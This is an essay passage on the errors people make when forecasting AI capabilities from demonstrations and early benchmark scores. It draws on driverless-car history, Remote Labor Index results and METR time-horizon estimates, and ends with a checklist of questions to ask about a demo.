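Forecasters can just as easily make the opposite mistake and assume that a system that performs badly will be useless for years. No car got further than 7.32 miles in the 2004 desert race, and the press called the event a failure. Five cars finished the next year's race.

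A more recent example is the Remote Labor Index, which Mazeika and colleagues introduced in a paper of the same name in October 2025. It tests AI agents on real freelance projects that people had been paid to do, and measures how often the agent's work is judged at least as good as the professional's. The best agent at the time scored 2.5%. Thirteen months later, Claude Fable 5.2 scored 41.3%, and Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra each scored about 21%, according to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (November 2026).

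A system can make a lot of progress and still score near zero if a project fails whenever any one part of it fails. Suppose each project has ten parts. A system that gets each part right 69% of the time would complete about 2.5% of projects, and one that gets each part right 91.5% of the time would complete about 41%. The success rate on each part rose by a third, while the share of projects completed rose more than sixteenfold. Someone who looked only at completed projects would have missed how close the earlier system was to being useful.

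Even with the new score, the model failed on most projects. A client who can quickly recognise bad work might be happy to try it first on everything, but other clients would have to hire someone to check its work. Anthropic was also reporting on its own product, run at a high effort setting, so an ordinary user might get worse results.

Specialists make this mistake too. In January 2026 Ajeya Cotra, a forecaster who now works at METR, predicted that the best 50% time horizon would reach about 24 hours by the end of the year, up from about five. Less than two months later, METR estimated that a new model, Claude Opus 4.6, had a horizon of about 12 hours. The estimate was very uncertain, with a 95% interval from 5.3 to 66 hours, and its lower end was barely above the previous model's score. Cotra (2026) wrote in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* that her forecasts already seemed much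 too conservative, even though she had started from a trend that most people would have considered aggressive.

### What to ask about a demonstration

Some questions would have helped viewers in 2016, and they apply equally well to an AI agent that builds an app on stage:

- **Who chose the task?** Otto's road and hour suited its truck. A demonstration is better evidence if somebody outside the company sets the task on the day, as DARPA did.
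- **How many attempts did it take?** A car that needed help every 3 miles could still produce a flawless 12-mile film after enough takes. The number matters much less if a computer can reliably reject the failures, as with a proof.
- **Who was ready to step in?** The person in Tesla's film did nothing on that drive, but drivers had taken over on others. With an AI agent, the helper may be an engineer who rewrites the instructions between attempts.
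- **Does it work again, and on a slightly different task?** GPT-6.2 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 look similar on single tries at easy questions, but not on sixteen.
- **What does a mistake cost, and who would catch it?** A success rate of 41% may be enough for a draft that a client will read, and 99.9% may be too low for a car.
- **How has the failure rate changed on the same test?** Waymo's fourfold improvement in one year was a poor guide to the next. A year or two of results is rarely enough to separate a trend from a lucky start or an easier test.

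Companies often don't disclose details such as how many attempts a demonstration took, and their silence is only weak evidence that the details are unfavorable. A forecaster who can't get this information should give a wider range of dates rather than assume the worst.

### Reasoning from one case

Driverless cars are only one technology, no matter how many people made forecasts about them, so their delay cannot show how often a long wait follows an impressive demonstration.

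People also chose this example because the forecasts failed. A technology that arrived soon after its first good demonstration is less likely to become a cautionary tale. Christiano reported in 2023 that his own predictions about AI over the previous seven years had missed about equally often in both directions. His count is unaudited and covers only one forecaster, but it is a reason to doubt any rule that AI always arrives later than expected.

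Cars also had some unusual disadvantages. A company has to buy and maintain each vehicle, fit a computer into it and get permission to operate, often one place at a time. The developer of a language model can run it in a data centre and send an improved version to millions of users in a day. This removes some causes of delay, but a fault can reach all those users just as fast.

Even for cars, the length of the delay depends on which product the forecaster meant. Forecasters would learn more from a long list of technologies that had impressive early demonstrations, if the list were drawn up before anyone knew how those technologies turned out.
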